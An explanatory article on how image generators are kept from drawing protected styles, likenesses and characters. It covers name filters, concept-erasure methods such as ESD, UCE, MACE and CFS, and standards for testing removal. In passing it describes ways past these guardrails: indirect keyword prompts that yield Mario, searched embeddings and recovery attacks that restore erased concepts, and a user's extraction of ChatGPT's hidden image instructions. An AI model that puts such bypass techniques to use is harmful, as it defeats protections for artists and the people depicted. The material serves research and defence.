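# Blocking Styles, Likenesses and Characters in Image Generators: Erasure, Similarity Filters and Tests of Removal

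## Why a style, a likeness or a character cannot be blocked like an exact copy

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Its developers train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures, and it can then draw scenes that appear in none of them. It can also draw Nintendo's Mario in a new scene, put a real actor's face into an invented photograph, or paint a harbour in a living painter's style. Artists, performers and film studios have objected, and companies that run generators have responded with guardrails, which are measures that keep a system from making or showing certain pictures.

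Researchers use the term "target concept" for whatever a guardrail should stop. Most of the attention goes to two approaches, concept erasure and similarity filters. Concept erasure, which some papers call unlearning, changes the model so that it no longer produces the target. A similarity filter blocks any request or image that comes too close to a protected reference, without changing the model. Both require someone to decide what counts as the target, and for styles, faces and characters that means judging resemblance.

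### Exact copies and resemblances

Exact copies are easy to block. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each known file and stores it in a database. If a new file's hash is already there, the file is a copy. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes two types of hashing. Cryptographic hashing finds only identical files, while perceptual hashing also finds pictures that look very similar, such as a shrunken version of the same photograph. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse recommends that certain online services use hash matching, which suits this task because the services are looking for pictures that somebody has already identified.

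Generators sometimes produce near copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) gives the example of a model that, given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", produced an image nearly identical to a portrait in its training data. Anyone who holds the training pictures could catch that output with a near-duplicate search. But perceptual hashing compares images without identifying what they depict, as Ofcom points out, so two very different pictures of the same object will not match. The search would therefore miss a new drawing of Mario on a skateboard, because no database contains a near copy of it.

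A style is a way of making pictures that stays recognisable when the subject changes, such as a palette, a kind of line or a habit of lighting. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) quotes an anonymous artist who reported that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-made imitation of McKernan's style. Such an imitation need not copy any one painting. The borders of a style are also hard to draw. In 2025 OpenAI blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed the styles of studios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Users made large numbers of pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli, though ChatGPT sometimes refused those requests. Many people associate Ghibli's look with one director, Hayao Miyazaki, so it is not obvious whether it counts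 as a studio's style or an artist's.

A likeness is the recognisable appearance of a real person, above all the face. A realistic generated photograph of the actor Daniel Craig is a plain example. In 1992 an American federal appeals court considered a less obvious one, an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and long gown turned large letters on a game-show set. The court found that it evoked the presenter Vanna White strongly enough to support a claim, although the advertiser had used neither her name nor her picture. In an earlier New York case the advertiser had hired a look-alike of Jacqueline Onassis, so the face in the picture was somebody else's. Software that only compares faces would probably not flag the robot, and might or might not flag the look-alike.

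A character is a fictional figure that viewers recognise from distinctive features, such as Mario's red cap, moustache and blue overalls, whatever the pose or setting. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares characters to general concepts that can appear in many poses, sizes and variations, which makes many methods for catching near-verbatim copies hard to apply. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) discusses the prompt "an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora", which produced a dark-haired man with stubble, a brown jacket, a white shirt and a pouch across his shoulder. The prompt mentions none of those details, but all of them belong to Indiana Jones. It is unclear how many the model could change before the man was no longer recognisable as that character. If he also had Harrison Ford's face, the picture would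 raise a question of likeness as well.

The legal scholar Matthew Sag, whom the Copyright Office cites, argues that a model is more likely to reproduce a work if the law protects it at a more abstract level, and he calls this the Snoopy problem. This is to be expected, because a model is trained on many different pictures of a famous character, and those pictures share the features that make the character recognisable.

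United States law treats characters, styles and likenesses differently, so developers have different reasons to block each. Copyright can protect a character apart from any single picture of it, and in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015) a federal appeals court applied that principle to the Batmobile. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes film studios' suits against the generator company Midjourney, which also rely on copyright. The Copyright Office explains that copyright does not protect style as such, because the statute excludes ideas and methods. An imitation can still infringe if it also takes protected elements of a particular work, and rules against passing off may apply. The scholar Benjamin Sobel disagrees in part, arguing that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time. Likeness falls mainly under state rights of publicity. Most states recognise such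 a right, but they define it differently, and many cover only commercial uses. The Copyright Office recommended a new federal law against unauthorised digital replicas, meaning realistic but false depictions of a person, but advised against including style in it.

### Why a list of names fails

The simplest guardrail is a list of banned names, but it misses indirect prompts, which describe the target without naming it. Luxi He and colleagues tested such prompts with 50 popular characters, using a vision-language model (a system that takes both images and text) to decide whether each picture showed the character. The open model Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters when the prompt included the name, and about 48% when a description of about 60 words replaced it. A name filter would have blocked none of the roughly 24 characters produced from descriptions. The size of the drop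 from roughly 30 is uncertain, because the vision-language model was right only 82.5% of the time.

The description does not have to be careful either, since the two keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew both from descriptive keywords. Users can therefore generate a protected character by accident, and blocking a list of names does not prevent this. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in newer systems. Of the fourteen generators it tested in March 2026, three refused about 80% of the prompts that named a character, celebrity or brand. The average refusal rate for indirect prompts across all fourteen was only 7 to 8%.

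The list also blocks requests unrelated to the target. The characters in the 2024 study include Elsa and Link, and the brands in the 2026 study include Apple. A filter that searches for those words would refuse requests for a birthday card for an aunt called Elsa, a chain link fence or an apple in a fruit bowl. Similarly, a rule against one person's name affects everyone who shares it. A developer can reduce these errors by having a language model read the whole request in context. The guardrail then relies on the model's interpretation instead of a list, and that interpretation can be wrong.

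### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

The prompt "videogame, plumber" works nearly as well as "Mario" because of how these models learn. Most research on erasure concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, the model family that erasure researchers use most.

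Training works as follows. An encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the picture remains visible. A neural network then receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make this error small on average:

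‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To predict well, the network has to learn what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. It cannot store them all. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that the weights of Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000. The Lotz portrait shows that the weights store a few pictures almost whole, but most of what they hold must be patterns shared by many pictures.

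Generation runs the process without an original picture. *A-STAR* (2023) describes the sequence: encode the prompt, draw a latent of pure random noise, run a fixed number of denoising steps, and decode the result into an image. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current latent and the program removes some of it. Fifty steps is typical. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt, which is another reason matching against known files fails.

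The prompt enters as an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A text encoder such as CLIP produces one such list for each word or part of a word. The network reads them through a mechanism called cross-attention:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each location in the latent supplies a query Q, and each word supplies a key K and a value V. The product of query and key measures how relevant a word is to that location. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the products in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. The location then receives a mixture of the values in those proportions. *A-STAR* shows that in a picture of a cat and a bird, the attention map for "cat" is strongest where the cat is. Several erasure methods alter the keys and values because words reach the image through them.

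The prompt "videogame, plumber" can produce Mario without naming him. When He and colleagues compared ways of choosing such keywords, words that often appeared with a character's name in the captions of LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, worked better than words whose embeddings were close to that of the name. This suggests that the network has learned from its training data to associate the character with many ordinary words besides the name.

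One more device strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a network to draw pictures by category, such as a breed of dog, and randomly blanked out the category label during training, so that the network could predict the noise both with a label and without one. In a text-to-image model the prompt takes the place of the label. During generation the program asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

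ε̃ = ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The bracket contains the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt, and w scales that difference. For example, if the network predicts 0.3 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the program uses 0.9 when w = 2. A larger w gives images that fit the prompt better but vary less. A negative prompt uses the same arithmetic to steer away from a concept. If the program replaces the blank prompt with "red hat", each step moves the image away from red hats.

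In this procedure, the program draws Mario's cap and moustache with weights that it also uses to draw other people's. It never looks Mario up, and it has no entry for him that a developer could delete.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the architecture of a general-purpose model, a different approach from DALL·E 3. Results from Stable Diffusion may not apply to such systems.

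### Where a guardrail can act

Developers can intervene at five points, starting with the training data, where they can leave out pictures of the target. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports filtering training data in this way to reduce personal information and explicit material. This is laborious for a famous character, who also appears in fan art, on lunchboxes and in the background of holiday photographs. Filtering the data also doesn't change a model that has already been trained, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that retraining takes a lot of computation.

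The second point is the weights, which erasure methods change by further training or direct editing. The third is the signals inside the model while it generates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes methods that alter the guidance, and others that find and suppress the unwanted part of the text embedding before it reaches the network. Neither kind changes the weights. Papers label these methods differently. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) classes guidance methods as "post-hoc correction", although they act before the image exists.

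The fourth point is the request, which a service can refuse or rewrite. ChatGPT's hidden instructions for DALL·E, which a user extracted, apparently ruled out the styles of artists whose latest work dates from after 1912, and required ChatGPT to change descriptions of copyrighted characters into descriptions of different ones. The last point is the finished image, which a detector can inspect before the user sees it. Companies combine these measures. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks the request first, and a second model then checks all the image generator's inputs and the picture it produces.

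Checks on prompts and finished images are part of the service around a model, so they don't apply when someone downloads the model and runs it themselves. The three downloadable models that Hoag and colleagues ran on their own machines refused no prompts, while all eleven commercial services refused at least some. The effects of changing the training data or the weights remain in the downloaded model, which is a large part of the appeal of erasure. But anyone who downloads an erased model can also retrain it and give it any input, so they may soon recover a concept that erasure has only made hard to reach.

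## How erasure methods change an image model

Stable Diffusion has no separate record of Mario to delete, so erasure methods have to change what the model computes when a user asks for him. Every method needs a way to specify the target, and most use the concept's name. It is therefore unclear how well the erasure works on prompts that don't contain the name.

### Fine-tuning with negative guidance

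Much of the later work builds on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). A negative prompt steers a model's predictions away from a concept, but anyone who runs the model can leave the prompt out. ESD makes the effect permanent by training the model to make the steered predictions without the prompt.

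The method starts from a statement about probability. The more strongly the original model associates an image x with the concept c, the less often the erased model should produce x:

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ\*(x) / P_θ\*(c | x)^η

Here θ\* stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns P(c | x) into a comparison between how probable x is with the prompt and how probable it is without one. A diffusion model's noise prediction also indicates, up to a scale factor, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Putting these together gives a target for the noise prediction:

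ε_θ(z_t, c, t) ← ε_θ\*(z_t, t) − η · [ε_θ\*(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ\*(z_t, t)]

ESD subtracts the bracketed term, which is the difference that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. In the earlier example, the original network predicted 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With η = 1, the erased network learns to predict 0.1 for that prompt. If its prediction without a prompt stays at 0.3, guidance with w = 2 now gives −0.3, where the original model gave 0.9. Stronger guidance makes the prompt push the image further away from the concept.

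Training requires the target's name but no pictures of it. The model being trained generates partly denoised images from a prompt such as "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in each image twice, with the prompt and without it. The training program combines the two predictions using the formula and adjusts the new model's weights so that its own prediction moves closer to the result. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps per concept.

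The result depends on which weights the program may adjust. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures in other artists' styles, whereas ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him. The researchers therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

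This recommendation makes sense if the aim is to protect other painters, but it ties the erasure of a style closely to the artist's name. Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent ESD even with access to the weights, but later experiments have shown that they can. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, suggest that the cause is the training target, which contains the concept only as a named prompt. Training may therefore suppress the concept only for prompts whose embeddings lie near that name.

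Later experiments often include two simpler methods that do not need the target's name. One of these, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the error in predicting noise on pictures of the target. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a key component of methods for making a model forget particular training images. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole concepts.

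The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to produce the target more readily. It then takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original weights, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the original:

θ_erased = θ_original − α · (θ_fine-tuned − θ_original)

The subtraction is the same whatever the user types. The strength of the edit, α, is difficult to choose because a large value also harms unrelated pictures. Pham and colleagues choose it by finding many different embeddings that evoke the target and checking how strong the edit must be to stop them from doing so.

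### Solving for new attention weights

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights towards a target in many small steps, but a developer can calculate the best weights for the cross-attention layers directly. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for doing this, called UCE.

Each cross-attention layer contains a matrix W_k that turns a word's embedding into a key and a matrix W_v that turns it into a value. Both are linear, so the edit is an ordinary least-squares problem. The developer makes a list E of concepts to erase and a list P of concepts to preserve, and gives each concept in E a replacement. UCE then looks for a new matrix W that minimises

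Σ_{i∈E} ‖W c_i − W_old c_i\*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum is the erase term. It asks the new matrix to treat the target's embedding c_i as the old matrix treated the replacement c_i\*. For an artist such as Kelly McKernan the replacement is "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. The second sum is the preserve term, which asks the matrix to treat every concept in P as before. Because the whole expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

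W = (Σ_{i∈E} W_old c_i\* c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} W_old c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σ_{i∈E} c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The developer does this once for the keys and once for the values in each layer. The whole edit takes less than a minute and needs no pictures.

The two terms can conflict when a preserved concept resembles the target. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, with the target at (1, 0) and a similar painter at (0.8, 0.6). One row of W has to raise its output for the target by 1 and keep its output for the painter unchanged. Its first weight must rise by 1, which adds 0.8 to the painter's output, so its second weight must fall by 1.33 to cancel that. The output for a concept at (0, 1), which shares nothing with the target, then falls by 1.33, a larger change than the target's. Adding that concept to P would force a compromise, because two weights cannot satisfy three independent conditions.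 Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so each row can satisfy many more conditions, but compromises become necessary as the lists grow.

The name "UCE" also covers edits with different preserve lists and replacements. Gandikota and colleagues explicitly preserved other artists when they erased styles, but preserved nothing explicitly when they erased objects. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) tests UCE with the empty prompt as the replacement and no explicit preserve list. A poor score for that configuration may not apply to an edit that replaces "Kelly McKernan" with "art" and preserves hundreds of other artists.

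Even after an edit moves one embedding, another can still produce the old keys and values, as Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They solve for an embedding c′ that makes W_new c′ as close as possible to W_old c, the original output for the target. After UCE had erased nudity, this c′ brought it back. Their method, RECE, erases c′ with the UCE formula, derives another such embedding from the edited model, and can repeat the cycle. Erasing c′ without restriction badly damaged unrelated pictures, so RECE adds a penalty that keeps c′ small. The procedure takes about three seconds.

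### Erasing many concepts at once

A company facing complaints from many artists would need to erase hundreds of concepts from one model. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. They checked the model on ordinary captions using the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well a picture matches its caption. With 100 artists erased, the score was 30.08, close to the original model's 31.32. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.06, and the pictures also became much worse.

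Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to erase up to 100 concepts. It addresses a problem that UCE does not. The text encoder mixes information between words, so the words around a target carry traces of it. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore removes these traces from the surrounding words first. To erase "airplane", it takes a prompt containing that word and a copy in which "sky" replaces it. A least-squares edit then gives the other words in the first prompt the keys and values they have in the second. "Airplane" keeps its own keys and values at this stage.

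MACE next trains a small add-on, called a LoRA, for each concept. A LoRA represents a change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones, which leaves far fewer numbers to train. The original model generates eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program marks where the target is in each. Training then minimises

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map for a word in the target phrase and M is a mask that keeps only the marked region. The add-on learns to stop that word from influencing the part of the picture where the target would appear.

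Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, when the picture contains less noise. A portrait of the actor Paul Walker begins as a vague face that could become anyone, and his features emerge later. Changing the early steps would also affect images of Paul Wesley and other people called Paul. Lu and colleagues report that focusing on the later steps helps most when many targets share names or words, and only slightly otherwise.

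The last stage combines the add-ons. Averaging them makes them interfere with each other, so MACE solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that gives each target phrase the output its own add-on would have given. A preserve term limits changes to everything else. The finished model has new attention weights and no separate modules to load.

Training one add-on per concept is slow, and ScaPre, from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*, returns to direct calculation. Its authors argue that large closed-form edits fail because the embeddings of different targets overlap, so the changes for one target conflict with those for another. They obtain a first version of W from an equation of a standard type, the Sylvester equation:

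B W + W A = V\* C_Eᵀ

C_E contains the embeddings of all the targets, and V\* contains the outputs that should replace the old ones. The matrix A penalises large weights in directions that the targets' embeddings use heavily, where conflicts are most likely. B gives each output channel of the layer a score between 0 and 1, based on how well the channel's activity predicts whether the input contains a target, measured by mutual information. Channels with high scores shrink more, so channels that mostly serve other content change less.

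A second stage pulls this solution partway back towards the original matrix. It compares how the layer's output channels vary together before and after the edit, rather than comparing individual weights. This stage may do more than the description suggests. Deng and colleagues say that V\* is often zero, for complete forgetting, but the equation as printed then has only one solution, W = 0, which would make the layer ignore the prompt entirely. The second stage would then have to restore everything else the layer did.

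ScaPre takes 120 seconds to erase 50 concepts. In the ScaPre paper's test on 50 kinds of object, a classifier still recognised 3.9% of the targets after ScaPre and 78.9% after MACE. UCE suppressed all of them, but image quality collapsed.

These formulas assume Stable Diffusion's design, which many newer generators don't share. *EraseAnything++* (2026) points out that FLUX, a more recent open model, has no separate cross-attention layers for UCE, MACE or ESD-x to edit. FLUX also predicts a direction of movement from noise to image instead of the noise itself, so ESD's training target does not fit it without changes. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) avoids both problems by applying least-squares edits to FLUX's embedding layers. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE depends on the denoising schedule, so it also cannot handle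 autoregressive generators, which build an image one piece at a time.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

A company that runs its own service can leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene each time someone submits a prompt. Several recent methods do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, a feature represents something recognisable, such as a particular person. One method, *SAeUron* (2025), suppresses features inside the denoising network and slows generation by about 10%.

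*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Counterfactual Feature Steering (CFS), which acts earlier, in the text encoder. CFS aims to erase one person, such as Barack Obama, without affecting similar people, such as Joe Biden. It first trains an autoencoder on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities, which takes about two hours. The same autoencoder can then be used to erase any of those people. It turns the encoder's activations for each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of feature values, z_t, where t is the token's position in the prompt, not the denoising step.

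To find the direction for Obama, the method divides the prompts into those that name him and those that do not. It selects the 48 features that best meet two criteria: consistent activity in the first group and weak activity in the second. At each position, it takes the average values of those features in the Obama prompts, μ_f, and subtracts their averages in the other prompts, μ_r. Scaling the result to length one gives the target direction d_t.

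When a user submits a prompt, CFS measures how far each token lies along that direction:

a_t = max((z_t − μ_r) · d_t, 0)

It then subtracts that amount, multiplied by a strength s between 0 and 1:

z_t′ = z_t − s · a_t · d_t

Suppose "Obama" scores 3 and another word in the prompt scores −1. At full strength, CFS moves "Obama" back by 3, to the average for prompts about other people. At s = 0.5, it would move "Obama" back by 1.5. The other word's score is negative, so a_t is zero and CFS does not change it. Subtracting a fixed amount such as 5 from every token would push "Obama" to −2 and the other word to −6. Concept Steerers, an earlier method that also works in the text encoder, subtracts a fixed vector in this way. Shivam and colleagues report that such methods often damage pictures at high strengths.

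The last step converts the change in features back into a change in the encoder's activations, and the unmodified generator continues from there. The sparse autoencoder isn't strictly necessary. Applying the same subtraction directly to the encoder's activations erased the target slightly better but changed similar people's faces more.

CFS measures alignment in the encoder's representation of the prompt, so it can respond to some indirect prompts. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% as much alignment as the name Elon Musk, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%. At full strength, CFS removes all the alignment it detects, but not information about Musk that lies outside its chosen direction. The averages are also specific to each position in the prompt, so they may be less reliable when a name appears where it rarely did in the 4,000 prompts, such as at the end of a long description.

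CFS leaves what the generator has learned about Obama intact. It is intended for hosted services and is, in the paper's words, "not a tamper-resistant removal mechanism for users controlling the serving code". Anyone running the model on their own machine could delete the few lines of code that apply the subtraction. Because the subtraction is easy to turn off, the provider of a hosted service can conveniently switch the erasure on for one target and off for another without keeping a separate copy of the model.

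### Training on more than a name

A name is only one way to evoke a person or character, so several newer methods try to cover others. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly erases the target and finds an embedding that brings the target back. It then returns to the original model and erases the target once, steering away from all the embeddings it found. An anchor concept in the training objective helps preserve ordinary pictures.

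Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, use ordinary language instead of a search. They describe a keyword as a single point in a much larger region of prompts that evoke the same concept. Adding noise to a prompt's embedding, for instance, often leaves the concept in the picture. Their addition to existing methods, Diversified Unlearning, places the target in many contexts. For methods that train on the model's predictions, the erase term becomes

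‖ε_θ(context + target) − ε_θ\*(context + anchor)‖²

averaged over the contexts. If the target is Barack Obama and the anchor is "a man", the model learns to treat "Barack Obama waving" as the original model treated "a man waving". The context is the same on both sides, so training has no reason to erase waving. The researchers also argue that a prompt with a context overlaps less with similar concepts than the bare name does, which should reduce collateral damage.

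Erasing the embedding of a full prompt fails for methods that edit cross-attention directly, because the text encoder blends the name with its context and the edit also partly erases context words such as "waving" or "smiling". For these methods, Diversified Unlearning changes only the tokens of the name. It mixes each token with the tokens at the same position in a set of context prompts, averages the results, and adds the context prompts to the list of prompts to preserve.

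The example prompts all contain the target's name, so the training does not directly cover a request such as "videogame, plumber". Pham and colleagues still found that it made the model more resistant to He and colleagues' indirect prompts than keyword-only training did, which suggests that some of the effect carries over to such requests.

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that more text cannot solve the problem, because the model may still be able to draw the target whatever is done to the target's names. They train on pairs of pictures, one showing the target and the other edited to remove the target but keep the scene. For Van Gogh, they made 1,000 pairs by matching each of 100 pictures with ten realistic versions of the same scene. For the singer Taylor Swift, they used 50 pairs in which an invented face replaced hers, and for nudity, 109 pairs in which the edit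 added clothes.

The training program adds noise to the latent of the first picture, z_src, which gives z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε. The coefficients α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise at step t. Normally the network should predict ε, which would lead back to z_src. VisualErase asks for the prediction that would lead to the counterpart's latent, z_ref:

ε_target = (z_t − α_t z_ref) / σ_t = ε + (α_t / σ_t) · (z_src − z_ref)

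The second form shows that the network must learn to predict the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, as if the brushstrokes or Swift's face were also noise to remove.

VisualErase trains the network to make this prediction both with the original prompt and with an empty one, so the prediction without a prompt also learns to avoid the concept. ESD uses the original model's prediction without a prompt as a reference point and sets no new target for it. VisualErase also trains the network on noisy versions of the counterparts, with a loss term that keeps its predictions close to the original model's, so that it can still draw ordinary scenes. In the paper's own Van Gogh test, none of seven recovery attacks succeeded.

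The drawback is that someone has to supply pictures of the target and decide what each should look like without it. For a person's likeness, a new face is a fairly natural choice, as is a realistic rendering of the same landscape for a painter's style. The choice is harder for a fictional character, which Xiang and colleagues did not test. A picture of Mario could be paired with a different plumber in the same pose or with somebody else in Mario's outfit, but a model trained on the second pairing would learn to keep the red cap and blue overalls.

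## What it would mean for a concept to be removed

Suppose a developer erases Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion, and the prompt "a harbour in the style of Van Gogh" now gives a plain, realistic harbour. The model may have lost the information that let it draw his brushwork, or only the link between that information and his name. The picture alone isn't enough to tell which. Whether the erasure counts as a success depends on the standard, and researchers use at least three.

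### Three standards

The weakest is a prompt standard: the target does not appear for a given set of prompts. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) defines success in roughly this way. If q is a prompt containing the target c\*, G is the erased model and F is a recogniser such as CLIP, then

F(G(q)) ≠ c\*

When a prompt contains any other concept, the recogniser should still find that concept in the picture. Testing for removal requires a list of prompts, several pictures for each, and an accurate detector. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) use 20 prompts per concept, none of them used in training, and generate eight pictures from each. If the target appeared in none of those 160 pictures, its true rate on similar prompts could still be nearly 2%, by the usual 95% confidence calculation. It could be much higher on other kinds of prompt.

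It is also unclear which prompts contain the target. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) uses a description of starry nights, cypress trees and thick brushwork in Arles to test models from which Van Gogh has been erased. The description does not name him, and the formula does not specify whether such a prompt contains the target.

An access standard is stronger because it requires that no input available at a stated level of access produce the target. A visitor to a website can type prompts, while someone who has downloaded the model can also choose an embedding directly, supply part of a picture or pick the starting noise. One input that produces the target is enough to show that the model fails this standard. Showing for certain that it passes would take a proof covering every permitted input, since even a thousand failed attempts leave other inputs untested. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues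 point out that methods for suppressing outputs offer no such guarantee in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a joint paper by computer scientists and legal scholars.

The level of access also needs an upper limit. A user who supplies three quarters of *The Starry Night* and asks the model to fill in the rest has supplied much of the style too. If the user is allowed to retrain the model on Van Gogh's paintings, probably no erasure could meet the standard.

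Benchmarks mostly test against these two standards. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) released a software library with twelve erasure methods and nine metrics. The metrics cover erasure, resistance to adversarial prompts, image quality and the retention of other concepts.

The most demanding is a reference standard, under which the erased model should behave like one trained from scratch without the target. George and colleagues call this never-trained model the gold standard. To apply it, researchers need such a model and a way of comparing two generators. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) proposes a score called FADE for the comparison:

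FADE = E_{x∼N}[log p_N(x) / p_E(x)] + E_{x∼E}[log p_E(x) / p_N(x)]

N is the never-trained model, E is the erased one, and both probabilities are for the same prompt. The first term averages over pictures from N and the second over pictures from E, so the score is zero only if both models give each picture the same probability. Suppose the never-trained model draws swirling brushstrokes 10% of the time for the prompt "Van Gogh". An original model that does so 80% of the time would score about 2.5. An erased model that does so 1% of the time would score about 0.2, because it draws swirls less often than a model with no knowledge of Van Gogh would.

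Training involves chance, so the measured difference between two models trained without the concept will not be exactly zero. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics* therefore trains three such models with different random seeds and uses the differences between them as the baseline. A model with the concept erased meets the standard if it is about as close to these models as they are to one another.

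A full test of removal takes a great deal of computation for an image generator. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 A100 GPU-hours, and a full test would need several such runs for every target. FADE scores can also mislead. In George and colleagues' test on three styles, their own method scored 130 and UCE was close behind at 138, although their detector still found the target style in 71% of UCE's pictures. One possible reason is that researchers can also compute FADE on prompts for everything except the target, where it measures how well the model has kept its other abilities. A low FADE score does not establish removal unless it comes from prompts for the target.

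### Avoidance and destruction

The standards concern a model's behaviour, whereas Lu and colleagues, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two accounts of how erasure changes the model internally. In guidance-based avoidance, erasure interferes with how a prompt steers generation, so the model produces something else but keeps its knowledge of the concept. In destruction-based removal, prompts still steer generation, but the model has become unlikely to generate the concept under any guidance or without a prompt.

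Bayes' rule makes the difference easier to see:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the model draws picture x without a prompt, and p(c | x) measures how strongly the model associates x with prompt c. Avoidance weakens this association, while destruction lowers p(x) itself for every picture of the target. ESD is hard to classify because its starting formula describes destruction, but its training covers only prompts that name the target. Lu and colleagues classify it as avoidance.

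The two mechanisms should produce different replacement images. After destruction, the name "Van Gogh" still steers the model towards his style, so the model draws something similar that it still can, probably the same thing each time. After avoidance, the name no longer steers the model towards that style, or steers it elsewhere, so the replacements should vary more. Lu and colleagues found this pattern: gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one replacement, while ESD produced varied ones. They concede that avoidance can produce consistent replacements too. UCE, for example, would do so if the developer set it to treat "Van Gogh" as "art". From several recovery probes, they conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

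Destroying a concept is not the same as meeting the reference standard, even if it sounds like the better outcome. A model trained without Mario could still draw moustached men in red caps without particular difficulty. Gradient ascent on pictures of Mario could make a model less likely to generate such men than one that had never seen him.

### What a model can draw without having seen it

A never-trained model might still draw the target. The reasoning, which Bogen and colleagues develop with Spider-Man as their example, goes roughly like this:

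1. An image generator can combine things it learned separately into a picture unlike any in its training data.
2. Viewers recognise a character by a combination of features, and most of those features also occur elsewhere.
3. A prompt can specify the combination without naming the character.
4. A model that never saw the character may therefore draw a recognisable version of it.

If this is right, getting an erased model to produce the target does not by itself prove that removal failed. Perfect removal also does not guarantee that the target will stay out of the outputs. A company would still need a filter to catch images of Spider-Man, and Bogen and colleagues point out that the filter would need information about what he looks like, so that information would remain somewhere in the service.

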